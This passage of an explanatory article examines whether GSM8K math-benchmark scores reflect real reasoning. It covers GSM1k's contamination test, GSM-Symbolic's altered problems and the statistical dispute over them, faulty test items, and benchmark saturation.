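This comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. As *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* explains, each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that number, without help from a language model. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale AI discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed. After a final audit, Scale AI dropped some of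 the remaining problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The finished set has 1,205 problems, although the paper's main text gives 1,250.

To check whether GSM1k matched GSM8K, Scale AI showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for finding the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In Scale AI's timed trial, people also found the two sets about equally hard.

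These are some of the results, all with the same prompt:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | −1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
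| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |

The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points. In the revised version, the largest drop is 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. The best models of the time showed little or no drop.

GPT-4 did slightly better on the new problems, though the difference could easily be chance. Scale AI tested the version available in April 2024, not the base model OpenAI scored in 2023, but the result is still good evidence that GPT-4's 92% did not come from memorized test answers. It doesn't show how much GPT-4 gained from the GSM8K training problems in its data, because GSM1k copies GSM8K's style and those problems would have helped on both tests.

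The size of the drop depends on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 2.3 points instead of 6.2. The scoring program also marked correct answers as wrong if they were in an unexpected format. This probably explains why DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 18.7% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other.

Scale AI then looked for signs of memorization. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so the researchers calculated the average probability per character that each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned them higher probabilities tended to lose more points on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The paper also labels this number r², but if 0.36 is the correlation itself, its square is only 0.13, a weak relationship.

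Several models did not fit the pattern. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their models scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Math-Shepherd scored 7 points lower on GSM1k, although it did not assign the GSM8K problems especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that judged steps in solutions, and Scale AI suspects that information about GSM8K solutions leaked through that second model. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, for example by keeping whichever version scores best.

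The best models may have lost so little because their developers kept test problems out of the training data, or because the models had become good enough at arithmetic problems that memorized answers no longer mattered. Scale AI leans toward the second explanation. Mistral Large showed no drop, while all the smaller models from the same company did, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only its largest model. Even models with large drops could solve most of the new problems, including Math-Shepherd, which got 75% of them right.

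### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant details

GSM1k shows whether a model can solve different problems of the same kind. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could still solve the same problem after small changes. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a final set with an added statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

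In one problem from the last set, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The task is to find how many kiwis he has. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The scores below are for the 100 original problems and three altered sets:

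| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

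Changing the names and numbers in the problems barely changed the strongest models' scores and lowered the others by a few points. Adding irrelevant statements lowered every score in the table by at least 18 points, and Phi-3-mini's by 67.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce steps from similar problems in their training data rather than really reasoning. A model that has often seen "but five of them" followed by a subtraction would subtract here too. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement, some models improved a good deal and others hardly at all.

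Another possibility is that the models assume every detail in a school problem matters. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. The two o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Some people might do the same, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not report a human trial. The closest evidence is from *GSM-Plus*, in which three adults did about as well on rewritten problems as on the originals.

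### The statistical criticism

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025 that the statistical test applied to the smaller drops, those from new names and numbers, should allow for uncertainty in both the original and altered scores. Each model's original score comes from only 100 problems, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points. GSM-Symbolic had treated the original score as exact when it tested whether the altered scores differed from it.

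In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. The critics treat each answer as a weighted coin toss, with the model's overall accuracy as the chance of success. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone should solve either every version of a problem or none, depending on whether they understand it, so scores should hardly vary from one set of 100 altered problems to the next.

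Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% on the altered problems, and its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The standard deviation would be about 4.1 points if each answer had an independent 79.1% chance of being right, and zero if the model always solved or always failed every version of a problem. The model was therefore somewhat more consistent than chance, but not perfectly consistent.

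In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, using a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. The change in score was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20, even before any correction for running 20 separate tests.

They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic played little part, since 98.3% of Gemma 2 9B's written calculations were correct on the altered problems, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. But a solution usually takes several calculations. With four per problem, the difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, well short of the actual drop of 8 points.

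The causes of the drops seem to differ between models. The drop for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, larger numbers did not explain the drop, but it was no longer significant when the worked examples in the prompt were worded differently. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these two drops except patterns learned in training. Memorization therefore probably raised some models' scores, but there is much less evidence for it across all models than the original paper suggested.

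The criticism doesn't explain the irrelevant-statement results, which Długosz and colleagues did not retest. GPT-4o's loss of 32 points is far too large to be due to chance.

All of these drops are for models from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 study reused the original paper's models, except the closed ones, so its results don't cover newer systems. Even in 2024, the best model, o1-preview, had smaller losses. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and its score fell 19 points when problems included irrelevant statements and only 2 when they included two extra conditions.

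### Faulty problems and the real ceiling

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found errors in the GSM8K test set itself. They had several leading models solve a random sample of 300 test problems, then inspected by hand every problem where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They removed 26 problems as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. The remaining 274 form a "platinum" version, on which a perfect score should be possible.

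By this count, 9% of the sample was faulty, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. Both figures are well above the 1.7% of problems on which OpenAI's contractors had disagreed in 2021. The method can also miss faulty problems, because nobody inspected the ones where all the models agreed with the official answer.

One of the removed problems begins with ten stalls of 20 cows each. Mr. Sylas buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in 8 of the stalls. Nothing in the problem shows which number of stalls is right. If there are ten, each gets 4 new cows and the answer is 8 × 24 = 192; if there are twenty, each gets 2 and the answer is 8 × 22 = 176.

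If 9% of the whole test is faulty, that is about 119 of the 1,319 problems. A solver that makes no mistakes could still score more than 91%, because it may choose the official reading of an ambiguous problem. Kimi K2, for example, scored 97.3%, so it missed about 36 problems. That is fewer than the estimated number of faulty ones, even at the 5% rate, which would give 66. The model must have given the official answer to many faulty problems, either by guessing what the writer meant or by having seen the answer before, so a higher score at this level isn't necessarily a sign of better arithmetic.

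Small differences between models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose two models solve every sound problem, but one matches the official answer on 70 of the faulty ones and the other on 50. Their scores would differ by 1.5 points even though they are equally good at arithmetic. Chance adds more uncertainty, since the margin of error on the difference between two models near 95% is about 1.7 points.

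Errors in a test's answer key can also change which model ranks first. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a study of ten other test sets, found that slightly more errors would have been enough to put the wrong model first. On the mislabeled examples, larger models matched the original, wrong answers more often than smaller models did, and the corrected answers less often.

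Models also make mistakes on problems that are not faulty. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 15 benchmarks in this way, and on most of them, every leading model they tested in early 2025 still made at least one mistake. Some of these mistakes were on elementary word problems.

### A saturated test

By April 2024, developers had reported GSM8K scores above 95% for the best models, and some soon stopped including the test in their announcements. Kimi K2 scored less than 3 points below 100%, and faulty problems may account for most of that gap.

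A benchmark in this state is saturated: the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 benchmarks, including GSM8K. Their definition doesn't involve human scores, because a test can still separate models that have all passed the human level. They measure saturation with an index based on the gap between the best model and the fifth best:

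index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or above as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The scores already mentioned allow a rough estimate of the index for GSM8K. The best score is 97.3%, and o1-preview's 94.9% on the full test is a cautious substitute for the fifth best. The gap of 2.4 points gives an index of about 0.76, which is high. If the real fifth-best score is closer to the top, the index is higher.

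That index value depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of problems, so GSM8K counts as having only 36 problems. With all 1,319, the standard error would be about 0.75 points and the index almost zero. When they used the full problem counts for all 60 benchmarks, the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their original saturation level.

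The larger allowance for error seems reasonable for GSM8K because the ordinary standard error accounts only for the choice of problems. It leaves out the effects of prompts, answer formats and faulty problems, which can easily amount to several points.

Models have also scored near the maximum on harder tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH in 2022. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).
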